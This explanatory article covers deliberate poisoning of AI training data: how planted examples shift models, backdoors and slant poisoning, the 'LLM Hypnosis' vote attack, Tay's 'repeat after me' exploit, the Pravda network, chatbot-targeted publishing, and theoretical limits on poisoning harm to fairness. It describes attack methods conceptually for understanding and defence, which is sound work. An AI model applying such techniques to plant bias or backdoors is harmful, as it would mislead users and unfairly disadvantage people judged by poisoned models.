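# Malicious poisoning of AI training data with biased or misleading content

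## What it means to poison training data with biased content

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data, the examples from which an artificial intelligence model learns, to change how the model behaves. The examples may be text, images or records such as loan applications. Some attackers want the model to fail, and others want it to respond to a hidden signal. In slant poisoning, the aim is to make the model favour a claim, group, brand or viewpoint in its ordinary answers.

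Models also pick up biases that nobody added on purpose. A hiring model trained on a company's past decisions tends to repeat any unfairness in them. A common view is that this accidental bias is a greater risk to most businesses than attackers are.

### How a model learns from examples

A bank might want software to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It collects records of past loans and labels each one "repaid" or "defaulted". The model is essentially a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A training program runs each record through the formula, measures the gap between the prediction and the label (the loss), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the average loss. After many rounds, the bank applies the formula to new applicants.

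Now suppose that an attacker supplied a share *p* of the records. This share is the poison rate. The quantity that training makes small is then

(1 − *p*) × average loss on the genuine records + *p* × average loss on the planted records.

The training program cannot tell planted records from genuine ones. When the planted fraction *p* is tiny, the planted records have little effect on the model as a whole. Their effect on a single subject can still be large, because it depends on how many genuine examples deal with that subject. For example, 100 planted pages about a little-known company make up 0.00001 per cent of a collection of one billion documents. If only 100 genuine pages discuss that company, half of the pages the model learns from about it are planted.

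Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by the same method, with the next word of a text as the label. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training the model's guesses are largely random, but after a great deal of text it favours "right", "around" or "back". Each example shifts the parameters slightly, and according to OpenAI the model keeps no copy of the sentence.

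However, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes work in which language models reproduced memorised training text word for word, including email addresses and phone numbers. Even so, nobody can find a poisoner's paragraph in a finished model and delete it, because its influence is spread across the parameters. Training a model to predict the next word also doesn't test whether the text is true, so a false sentence shifts the parameters in the same way as a true one.

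### Where outside material gets in

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, runs mostly on text from the web. In the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for its 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. A crawler, a program that visits pages and copies them, gathers the web portion, and Anthropic then removes duplicates and filters what is left. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), more than any staff could read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* treats this scale, together with the variety of sources, as a large opening for attackers. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) adds that an outsider can attack pretraining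 just by putting content on the web, whereas attacks on later stages require access to some later component.

Post-training turns a pretrained model, which simply continues text, into an assistant. Vassilev and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which people first write ideal answers to sample requests and the developer trains the model on them. People then compare alternative answers and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict those choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The datasets are small and carefully made, so one tampered example makes up a larger share of the data than one web page does in pretraining.

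The people who write and compare answers for AI training are often outside workers. Anthropic, for example, engages workers through data work platforms. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises the possibility that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply such data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that attackers could bias a model's preferences by manipulating the comparisons.

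Users can also contribute training data. OpenAI, for example, includes feedback from users whose settings allow it in its training material. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* how one user with no special access could exploit this. Because a language model's answers vary at random, a user can write a prompt that sometimes produces a false answer, then upvote the false answer and downvote the other. Once the developer trains on those votes, the model becomes more likely to repeat the false claim to all users. The attack works only if the developer trains on user votes, but it challenges the idea that tampering with post-training requires privileged access.

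Predictive AI models, which score or classify, still dominated industrial applications in early 2025, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A firm can train such a model on its own records of applications, transactions or sensor readings. Outsiders cannot add data directly to the firm's database, but they generate many of the records in it. Industrial plants, for example, often use data from daily operation to retrain the software that detects cyberattacks, because normal readings drift over time. An attacker who feeds in false sensor signals during retraining can teach the detector to classify a later attack as normal.

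Retrieval, unlike all of these, is not training. A chatbot with retrieval looks up web pages or documents when someone asks a question and uses them in its answer, but its parameters don't change. OpenAI gives website owners separate controls for training and search. The setting for its GPTBot crawler governs whether a site's pages may be used for training, and the setting for OAI-SearchBot governs whether they may appear in search results. A site can permit search and refuse training, and if it permits both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both. Retrieval can also supply information from after a model's knowledge cutoff. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1, so an accurate answer from that model about a later event must rest on something it looked up or something the user supplied.

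When a chatbot repeats a story from the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk, it may have absorbed the story in training or found it on a web page while answering. The distinction matters because the operator can stop the second by blocking the site, but text absorbed in training keeps influencing the model until someone retrains it. The term "LLM grooming", which means publishing large amounts of propaganda online in the hope that language models will absorb or cite it, covers both routes and so tends to blur them. NIST's catalogue lists tampering with material that a model reads while in use separately from data poisoning.

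### Degrading, backdoors and slant

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training set, by inserting examples or modifying existing ones. Tampering directly with a model's parameters is a separate attack, called model poisoning. The definition does not specify the attacker's aim, which largely determines how hard the attack is to notice.

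An attacker who wants to degrade a model tries to make it useless for everyone. In 2008, researchers demonstrated this on a spam filter. They added spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email to its training data, and the filter began to reject legitimate messages. Routine accuracy checks usually detect such damage.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In BadNets, the first attack of this type, researchers in 2017 added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images. The classifier learned to put any image with the patch in the attackers' chosen category. For language models, the trigger may be a word or phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes an attacker who also wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. Routine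 tests then miss the backdoor unless a tester happens to use the trigger.

Slant poisoning needs no trigger. The planted behaviour appears whenever someone raises the subject, so anyone can see it, but it is hard to recognise as planted. A model that favours one brand may have been trained on poisoned text or on genuine praise from many satisfied customers. Slanted text need not contain false statements. A thousand accurate articles about one party's scandals, with none about its rival's, could bias a model, and a filter that looks for falsehoods would miss them.

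NIST's catalogue has no separate category for biased content. The nearest entries are targeted poisoning and subpopulation poisoning. Targeted poisoning changes a model's output on a few chosen cases, and Vassilev and colleagues call it "notoriously challenging to defend against". Subpopulation poisoning changes the output for every case that shares certain features, which could mean that a lender's model treats all applicants from one district unfavorably. It requires little knowledge of the model, and the number of planted examples it needs grows with the size of the group.

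*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) sorts attacks by method into five overlapping groups: flipped labels, triggers, semantic poisoning, training data reduction and style manipulation. Flipping a label can be as simple as marking a hostile product review as favourable or recording that a rater preferred the worse of two answers, so the same technique can serve quite different aims.

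Research on language models has focused heavily on triggers. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) counts any attack on training or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset) as poisoning, yet it describes the simplest form as inserting a trigger. An attacker can choose a trigger that occurs nowhere else in the training data, so no other data contradicts the planted association, but biased content on a well-covered subject has to compete with all the other training data on it. A successful backdoor attack is therefore weak evidence that the same number of documents could change a model's account of an election or a war.

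### Bias that nobody intended

"Bias" has several meanings, some of them harmless. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* (2026) points out that AI systems often depend on bias to produce the desired result. In statistics, the word means a systematic distortion, unlike random errors, which balance out on average. The bias that concerns businesses is unfair or skewed model behaviour. When it is accidental, it is usually inherited from past decisions or unrepresentative data.

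*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), an earlier NIST publication, traces AI bias to institutions, statistics and human judgement. An institution can put a group at a disadvantage merely because most of its staff follow existing rules, and its records will then carry that disadvantage into any model trained on them. An unrepresentative sample can distort a model even if the developer is not prejudiced. People who design a system or interpret its output add their own errors.

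Training data can bias a system without anyone intending it. For example, developers built some face recognition systems mainly on photographs of white men, and those systems did a poor job of identifying women and people with darker skin.

Schwartz and colleagues observe that bias can enter a system "purposefully or inadvertently". The records may look the same in either case. A set of loan files that undervalues one group could result from past lending habits or deliberate tampering, and a model trained on it would learn the same bias either way.

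### Yeung's warning about deliberate bias

The face recognition example comes from *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident* (Yeung, 2018), which first discusses accidental bias and then considers what would happen if somebody introduced bias on purpose. Douglas Yeung is a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation. Scientific American published the piece on its former blog network in October 2018, and the World Economic Forum published a nearly identical text as *Hackers, AI and the risk from deliberate bias*. Both presented it as the author's own opinion.

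Yeung's most distinctive suggestion is that a corporation might release a biased dataset as bait, hoping that competitors would train their products on it and so lower the quality of those products and their customers' confidence. The plan works only if a competitor adopts the data and then fails to test the result. However, the corporation does not need to break into a competitor's systems, because the competitor adds the biased data itself.

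Yeung also expected ideological groups to see an opportunity in biased algorithms. Hate groups or political organisations could use them to exclude people by race, gender or religion, or cite their output as justification. Yeung also mentions redrawing electoral districts and restricting voting rights. Hostile states could use the same means to undermine a government's legitimacy or sharpen public divisions, as they reportedly did with social media posts and online advertisements. Yeung lists companies as possible culprits too, citing a US government study according to which biased algorithms could make it easier to mask discriminatory lending or hiring.

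Yeung calls such attacks "so insidious" because the attacker can plausibly deny intent. Many algorithms already learn from biased data, so an attacker could knowingly use such data without forging anything and, if challenged, claim the same oversight as everyone else. Strictly, this stretches the idea of poisoning. Someone who slips a dataset with known flaws into another party's training data has poisoned it, but a lender that knowingly trains its own model on biased records is hiding discrimination, not attacking someone else's system.

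Deniability also makes the threat hard to measure. Yeung concedes that malicious intent would be difficult to prove, and that this weakens deterrence. The lack of proven cases is therefore poor evidence that nobody has tried, though it doesn't show that anybody has. Yeung's article names no deliberate bias attack and instead describes possibilities, mostly involving systems that make decisions about people. It appeared four years before the release of ChatGPT and doesn't discuss chatbots.

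Yeung suggests that the attackers' motivation "may be beside the point". On this view, any bias is a concern because it is a structural flaw in the integrity of society's infrastructure. The remedies Yeung discusses are those already proposed for accidental bias: a more diverse workforce, more varied training data, and greater transparency about how algorithms reach their results.

An applicant whom a model wrongly rejects is harmed whether or not anyone intended the bias. US discrimination law partly reflects this. As Schwartz and colleagues explain, courts recognise both disparate treatment, in which a decision treats a person worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a group. A firm can be liable for disparate impact without intending harm. Motive matters much more to whoever has to defend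 the system, because an attacker can study a filter and try again, while old hiring records stay the same. NIST's publications reflect this difference. Its 2025 catalogue of attacks leaves out failures that arise without an adversary, and its 2022 publication covers bias at length, although Apostol Vassilev worked on both.

The argument over deliberate bias involves three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence. The first is that someone with realistic access could plant enough material in the training data to change what a model says or decides. Experiments can test this if they resemble the way companies build models. Vassilev and colleagues write that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used in training, but also that poisoning attacks are difficult to mount in the real world because they require control over the training process.

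Another claim is that people are already poisoning training data and that it works. Showing this requires evidence that links an attempt to a slanted answer and rules out retrieval and ordinary bias in the sources as the cause. The remaining claim is that deliberate poisoning matters less to most businesses than accidental bias does. This could be true even if poisoning is easy and common, because a firm's exposure depends on which models it uses, who can supply their data, and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

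## Recorded attempts, from spam filters to propaganda networks

Spammers, internet trolls, propagandists and advertisers have all tried to influence what AI systems learn. In some recorded cases the motive is obvious but nobody has reported an effect. In others a chatbot clearly repeated planted text, but it had probably looked the text up a moment earlier rather than learned it in training.

### Spam filters

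A statistical spam filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then scores new messages by the words in them. It updates the counts when a user marks a message as spam, so anyone who can email that user can supply training data.

Some early demonstrations tested ways to get past a spam filter without changing it. In 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on a filter called POPFile at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When he added random words to spam, the filter let through only 0.04 per cent of the altered messages. He then sent 10,000 messages to a single user, with a hidden image that signalled when a message got through, and used the results to work out which words the filter associated with legitimate mail. This second attack worked by exploiting what the filter had already learned, but it took far too much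 effort for one inbox.

In the same year, researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision (the share of messages labelled as spam that were spam) fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another.

In the 2008 spam-filter attack mentioned earlier, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, targeted SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. They filled spam messages with an entire dictionary and added them to the training data. Once these messages made up 1 per cent of a 10,000-message training set, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that it would have been useless to most users. The attack was harder than it looks from the 1 per cent figure, because the planted messages were so long. When they made up 2 per cent of the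 messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the whole original dataset.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a narrower attack. In their scenario, a dishonest contractor wants to stop a client from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the client spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and staff, and the filter learns to treat those names as signs of spam. With 100 such messages and an inbox of 5,000, the filter misclassified the rival's email 32 per cent of the time when the attacker could guess half its words. This is close to slant poisoning, since the filter still works normally for most other mail.

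These were laboratory results, and Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, remarked that he had not seen spammers using such attacks. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes at least four large attempts of this kind to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. User reports fed into the training data, so spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping to change what the filter classed as legitimate mail. Bursztein does not say whether the filter became worse.

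### Microsoft's Tay

Tay is probably the most famous case of users corrupting a chatbot, but the corruption may have involved little or no training. Microsoft gave Tay the persona of a 19-year-old American and released it on Twitter and two messaging apps in March 2016. Within a day Tay had praised Hitler and agreed that the September 11 attacks were probably an inside job, and Microsoft took it offline.

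Users of the message board 4chan tried for hours to provoke Tay, with little success, until one of them discovered that the bot would repeat any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Another user posted instructions within minutes. Many of the worst tweets were repetitions of this kind, which a bot can produce without learning anything from the text.

Some offensive replies came without that command, and observers disagree about why. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, Tay absorbed some of the trolls' language and later used it unprompted. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, for example, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". Smerity, in *TayAndYou*, argues that the original training data was already toxic. Many of Tay's most notorious replies were nearly exact copies of older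 messages, and Smerity thinks Tay may never have learned from its conversations. The Gervais reply fits either account, because a model trained on unfiltered tweets could produce it without 4chan's involvement. Tay also sent over 96,000 tweets in a day, so some were bound to be offensive.

The trolls' intent is clear because they discussed it openly. But if Smerity is right, they mostly exploited a badly designed feature, and Microsoft itself had collected the toxic training text.

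In a smaller but clearer case from the same period, a few people changed what a bot said to everyone else. The developer of the online game Bot or Not? opened a conversation with his own bot, and it answered with a racist slur. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* reports that the bot reused phrases it had picked up from players, and that a handful of people had bombarded it with racist messages.

### The Pravda network

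VIGINUM, the French government agency that investigates foreign digital interference, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 linked websites in three groups. The oldest sites date from 2013 and mainly carried local news for places in Russia and Ukraine. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the operators added sites for Russian speakers in Ukrainian towns. In June 2023 they launched five "pravda" sites for readers in France, Poland, Spain, the German-speaking countries, and Britain and the United States.

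VIGINUM points to TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea, as central to creating and running the sites, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *French security agency reveals Russian propaganda network*. VIGINUM also found technical similarities to Inforos, a network that the European Union has sanctioned and the United States believes is run by Russian military intelligence.

The sites use software to copy all their content from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and to translate it where necessary. One French article translated the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column". The five newest sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months.

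VIGINUM treated people as the sites' intended audience and did not discuss language models. It found that the operators had optimised the sites for search engines. The French site did not appear among the first results for broad searches such as "France Ukraine", but it could rank first for narrow ones such as "leader palestine syndicate".

Only weeks after the network was exposed, EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) reported that it had expanded significantly. By early 2025 it had 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions, according to *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank.

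#### How much it publishes

The most quoted figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, is a misreading of an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation. For *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), the group counted the articles that ten of the network's 97 sites published in 48 hours in January and February 2025. It then scaled the result up to the whole network and a full year, which gave an annual rate of more than 3.6 million. Retellings such as the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* presented this rate as a count for 2024.

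The estimate is also rough. The ten sites published 2,134 articles, more than half of them on a single Serbian-language site, so a different sample could have given a very different total. The researchers thought the estimate was too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including the one aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

Other counts suggest that the network published fewer than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Pulse-Z, a European news site, gives about 6,000 articles a day for that year, or roughly 2.2 million in total. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* puts the network's total output at just over 3.7 million articles, which would leave little more than 100,000 for all other years if 3.6 million had appeared in 2024.

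Output then rose sharply. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, found that it reached up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, according to Pulse-Z. By that November, ISD's *Link by link* (2025) put the total at more than 6 million.

All these totals include many copies. When American Sunlight Project researchers switched the sites for North Korea and Syria to English, they found identical articles on both. Because developers often remove duplicates from training data, a hundred copies of a story may have little more effect than one. Translations are harder to recognise as duplicates, and in a language with little other text online, they make up a larger share of the available text.

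#### Who it is for

Few people read the sites. The five "pravda" sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. Half of the 67 Telegram channels that the sites link to had eight subscribers or fewer. The pages have no search function, pictures overlap the text, and scrolling sometimes fails.

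The American Sunlight Project inferred from the huge output and tiny audience that the operators were publishing mainly for machines, and it coined the term "LLM grooming" for this practice. It also considered two other motives, and said all three could be true at once. The operators might want to saturate the internet so that news sites and encyclopedias would pick up their stories. They might also be relying on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a claim they have met several times, especially from several sources.

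The inference is reasonable, but the evidence also fits other explanations. The American Sunlight Project points out that the network was created in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. However, VIGINUM found that the sites for Ukrainian towns, the first of which date from April 2022, already had nearly the same design and worked on the same logic. The poor design may simply result from cheap automation, and search optimisation can reach people as well as crawlers. Pulse-Z quotes Joseph Bodnar of ISD, who thinks the network now reaches "real people who are doing research on Russia-related issues". According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), about 40 of the network's 150 sites are in Russian and use the names of Ukrainian regions, which suggests that the operators meant them for local readers.

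Researchers have nevertheless become more confident about the motive. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes the network as "almost certainly" intended to shape the responses of language models, although it cites no document or statement from the operators. The closest thing to an admission comes from John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there that more diverse information has more influence on "the training and the future AI", according to The Decoder. His remark shows that pro-Kremlin propagandists had thought of the strategy, but he was not speaking for the network.

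The network's effect on training is unproven. DFRLab found its pages in Common Crawl but could not test whether a model had learned from them, and auditors disagree about how often chatbots repeat its claims. According to Pulse-Z, Nina Jankowicz of the American Sunlight Project told the UK parliament that chatbots might cite the network simply because other outlets now publish less about Ukraine and the network can fill the gap quickly.

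#### Links from Wikipedia

The network's claims could reach training data through Wikipedia. VIGINUM recorded an early case from December 2023, when a user added two articles from the French site as sources for a day-old French Wikipedia page about a naval operation in the Red Sea. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, a March 2025 joint investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages.

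DFRLab sees signs of coordination in the pattern, but many of the links probably have innocent explanations. Nearly four in five are on the Russian and Ukrainian versions of Wikipedia, and most lead to crimea-news, one of the network's older sites. Some of the affected Ukrainian pages document Russian military losses, which a Kremlin propagandist would be unlikely to promote. People also link to the sites to refute them. On X, 153 Community Notes (corrections written by users) cited the network, mostly while debunking false claims.

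The text that a Wikipedia editor bases on a source matters more than the link to it, which alone gives a model no information about the war. Developers train models on Wikipedia, which made up 3 per cent of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3. Links may also lead search engines to treat a site as more important. ISD found links to Pravda articles on hundreds of media webpages.

### Poisoning as protest

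Some opponents of AI now poison data as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement that hopes to make future models useless by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. Propagandists, by contrast, benefit only if people trust the chatbots that repeat their claims.

One of the movement's forums is a subreddit that AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls r/poison, though the Reddit spokesperson it quotes calls it r/poisonai. It started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after the vice president bit him. For some time afterwards, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary gave rabies as the cause of death when people asked whether the president was dead.

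The AI search summary is much more likely to have retrieved the story than to have learned it in training, although AdNews writes that the model "absorbed" it. A change to the search results could also explain why the answer later disappeared. The members' intent is clear and they deceived a widely used product, but there is no evidence that they changed a model through training.

Reddit took no action against the forum because it regards the posts as obvious satire. A person reading the whole post would agree, since it gives the vice president's age as 205. A summary that keeps only the death and its cause omits the details that show it is a joke.

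Some artists poison their own pictures. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) discusses two tools that the University of Chicago developed in 2023. Glaze alters an image to make it harder for AI to process, and Nightshade makes the image harder to use in training. The alterations matter only to someone who feeds the picture to an AI system, which is why supporters present such poisoning as civil disobedience. Wilkowski is sceptical, and cites research which found that simple processing, such as resizing an image, can defeat such protections. An artist also has to settle on one protection, while someone who wants to copy the artist's style can keep trying different ways round it.

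### Governments and companies that write for chatbots

Evidence of intent is usually indirect, but in 2026 it appeared in contracts. Companies that do publicity work for foreign governments in the United States register with the Department of Justice, and their filings can include their signed contracts. *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, draws on such filings and a Guardian investigation.

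The clearest example is Clock Tower X, the company of Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump. It built ten websites about Israel as part of an Israeli campaign. The contract's tasks include creating websites and content that can influence how GPT words its answers. Common Crawl captured pages from these sites 912 times between January and June 2026, so the text was available to developers who use the archive. Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini also cited the sites in some tests.

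The other Israeli project in the article is the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which published 124 reports totaling more than 560,000 words in nine days. Nearly every title was a question that someone might ask a chatbot. The reports covered accusations of genocide, torture and famine in Gaza, and included tables and references to bodies such as the World Bank and Amnesty International. Journalists found no named staff and no sign that the institute existed as a separate legal entity.

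US filings connect the project to a company called Piro. Piro was working for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency, through the German arm of the advertising group Havas. Two orders totaled $1 million. After the first press reports, the institute disclosed the funding on its website but said the sponsor did not choose topics, see drafts or approve conclusions.

With web search on, ChatGPT found several of the institute's reports, but its output also included a warning about the controversy over the site's origin and funding. There is no evidence that any model has trained on the reports.

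Antipov distinguishes this kind of publishing from classic data poisoning, in which an attacker puts prepared examples directly into a training set. The distinction is less clear for models that learn from the web, where publishing a page can be enough to get it into the training data. The publisher's purpose is a better test, and by that test Clock Tower X's work is at least an attempt to influence a model's answers. The firm could, however, fulfill the contract through retrieval alone, without changing any model's training.

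Companies do much the same for themselves. Piro sells a service called AI Story Optimization, which takes account of how language models judge a page's credibility. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation or answer engine optimisation. Karin Du Chenne of the market research company Kantar told AdNews that Reddit has an above-average influence on such optimisation because people there write in normal human language. That influence gives companies a reason to plant praise in Reddit discussions. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University in Australia, compared the practice with r/poison, saying "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign".

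Paid text can end up in a model's parameters. DFRLab gave a large Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the openings of articles and had it continue them without looking anything up. The model reproduced almost word for word a press release about a documentary from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. When DFRLab gave it a company's name from another paid announcement, the model produced the correct phone number and web address.

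The press releases show that a model learned paid text, but Llama's training data ends in December 2023, and nothing suggests that the people who wrote them had AI in mind. Recalling a phone number is also very different from recommending a company. The Israeli contracts do establish an intent to influence models, but they don't show that a model learned anything.

### Attacks that leave no record

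Case reports cannot show how common poisoning is because they cover only attempts that somebody noticed. Reporters will write about a chatbot that praises Hitler or announces the death of a living president, but a chatbot's slight preference for one brand of mattress would probably go unnoticed. Unsuccessful attempts also go unrecorded. When a developer's filter discards planted pages, even the person who planted them may not know.

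The public knows about the attacks on Gmail's filter because a Google employee chose to describe them. Companies that train language models may hold similar records of suspicious pages or coordinated feedback, but outsiders cannot tell how many attempts they have detected.

Claims of success are easy to make without proof. Activists attract followers by claiming to have damaged ChatGPT, and a propagandist can impress a sponsor by publishing millions of articles, even if nobody reads them. An optimisation company can show a client a chatbot answer that mentions the client's brand, although the chatbot might have given the same answer anyway. Testing whether planted text affected a model through training would require switching off retrieval and comparing the model with an otherwise identical one that never saw the text. Outsiders usually cannot do this for a commercial chatbot, so researchers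 train smaller models of their own and plant the data themselves.

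## Models that make decisions about people: theory and experiments

Banks, employers and courts use predictive models to score applicants and defendants. These models are small enough that researchers can prove what planted records can do to them and retrain them a hundred times with different planted records, neither of which is practical for a large language model.

### How much error an adversary can force

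The basic theorem dates from 1988. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered a program that learns a yes-or-no rule from examples, some of which come from an adversary. The adversary controls a share *b* of the examples and can put anything in them. The adversary also has unlimited computing power, and knows the true rule and everything the program has learned so far. Kearns and Li proved that no program can guarantee an error rate of *e* or less unless

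*b* < *e* / (1 + *e*)

The adversary's share of the examples must be slightly smaller than the error rate the user will accept. A bank that wants to misjudge at most 10 per cent of applicants has no guarantee of meeting that limit once an adversary controls 9.1 per cent of its records.

The proof relies on two situations that produce identical data. Suppose that taxi drivers make up a share *e* of a bank's applicants, and that the bank can learn whether they repay only from its records. In one situation all of them repay, and the adversary plants records of taxi drivers who defaulted. In the other all of them default, and the adversary plants records of taxi drivers who repaid. The genuine records of taxi drivers make up (1 − *b*) × *e* of the data and the planted ones make up *b*, so the two shares are equal when *b* = *e* / (1 + *e*). The bank then sees as many taxi drivers repaying as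 defaulting in both situations, so any rule it adopts for them will be wrong in one of the two.

More data does not help, because a dataset ten times as large has the same even split. Below the limit, extra data helps, but the amount required grows quickly as the adversary's share approaches the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the minimum number of examples at least roughly doubles each time the gap between the adversary's share and the limit halves. The mathematical guarantee of a certified defence cannot be stronger than the theorem allows unless the defence makes further assumptions about the data.

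Kearns and Li also proved a limit on the damage when some rule fits the genuine data perfectly. If a program looks for the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, and has enough examples and computing time, its error stays below *e* as long as *b*, the share of records the adversary controls, is less than a quarter of *e*. An adversary who controls 0.1 per cent of the records therefore cannot push the error much above 0.4 per cent.

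Random mistakes do much less damage than malicious ones. Kearns and Li cite work by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird showing that programs can learn some families of rules even when nearly half of the labels are wrong, if the errors are random. Planted records don't cancel out because they all skew the model in the same direction. A loan officer's dislike of taxi drivers also skews decisions in one direction, so accidental bias can do as much damage as an attack of the same size.

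### Why small groups are easier to harm

A low average error can hide a high error for a small group. For example, a bank might have records of 10,000 loan decisions, 9,500 about a majority group and 500 about a minority, with half of the applicants in each group approved. An attacker then adds 100 invented refusals, about 1 per cent of the total. If all 100 are for minority applicants, the minority's approval rate in the records falls from 50 per cent to 41.7 per cent (250 out of 600). If they are all for majority applicants, the majority's rate falls only to 49.5 per cent (4,750 out of 9,600). The overall approval rate is the same in both cases, so checking it would not show which group the attacker had chosen.

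A model trained on the changed records may not reproduce these changes exactly. It might link some of the refusals to low income or high debts, depending on what the attacker wrote in the invented applications.

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved that an adversary can exploit small groups whatever learning method the developer uses, including methods designed to be fair. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard mathematical framework for studying what a program can learn from examples.) They measured unfairness as the difference between the two groups' approval rates. Let the minority be a share *s* of the population, and let the adversary control a share *b* of the data. In some learning problems, the adversary then has at least an even chance of increasing the difference by

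*b* / (2 × *s* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *b*))

or by the full 100 percentage points if the formula gives more than that.

When the groups are equal in size, an adversary who controls 1 per cent of the data can add 2 percentage points to the difference between them. When the minority is 5 per cent of the population, as in the loan example, the same adversary can add 10.6 points, while the model's overall error rises by only about 1 point. With 8.7 per cent of the data, the adversary can force a model to approve everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

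A bank that monitors accuracy might notice even a small rise in error, but Konstantinov and Lampert also constructed problems in which the model keeps the best possible accuracy and becomes unfair by at least *b* / (2 × *s*). In the loan example, that is 10 points for an adversary who controls 1 per cent of the data. The researchers warn that such a bias could go unnoticed for a long time, especially if, for privacy reasons, a firm does not record applicants' groups.

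Under a definition of fairness called equal opportunity, a model is fair if it approves the same share of the deserving applicants in each group. The formula then depends on the share of the population who belong to the minority and deserve approval, which can be smaller than the minority's total share. If half of the minority in the loan example deserve a loan, they are only 2.5 per cent of the population, and an adversary who controls 1 per cent of the data can force a difference of about 20 points between the two groups' approval rates for deserving applicants.

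These results describe worst cases, since the proofs use specially constructed problems and an adversary who knows everything. In many real problems the developer could do better. A bank could achieve perfect equality by approving everyone, but then it would not need a model. Group size still matters beyond these constructed problems. Konstantinov and Lampert showed that methods which balance accuracy against fairness can, with enough data, limit the added unfairness to a constant multiple of *b* / *s*, and that no method can do fundamentally better on all problems.

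Their theorems assume that the developer has a single dataset of unknown quality. The researchers cite earlier work in which even a small trusted dataset, such as a subset of verified records, greatly improved the results.

In these theorems the adversary controls a random subset of the records, much like an outsider who submits false applications along with everyone else's. An insider who can choose which genuine records to alter or delete has more power, and theorists call this stronger attack nasty noise. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two attacks for programs with limited computing time. They found that the answer differs dramatically between programs that must work for every possible population and those that need to work for only one. Konstantinov and Lampert's limits also apply to the stronger attacker, but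 when they wrote, nobody had established whether that attacker could do even more harm to fairness.

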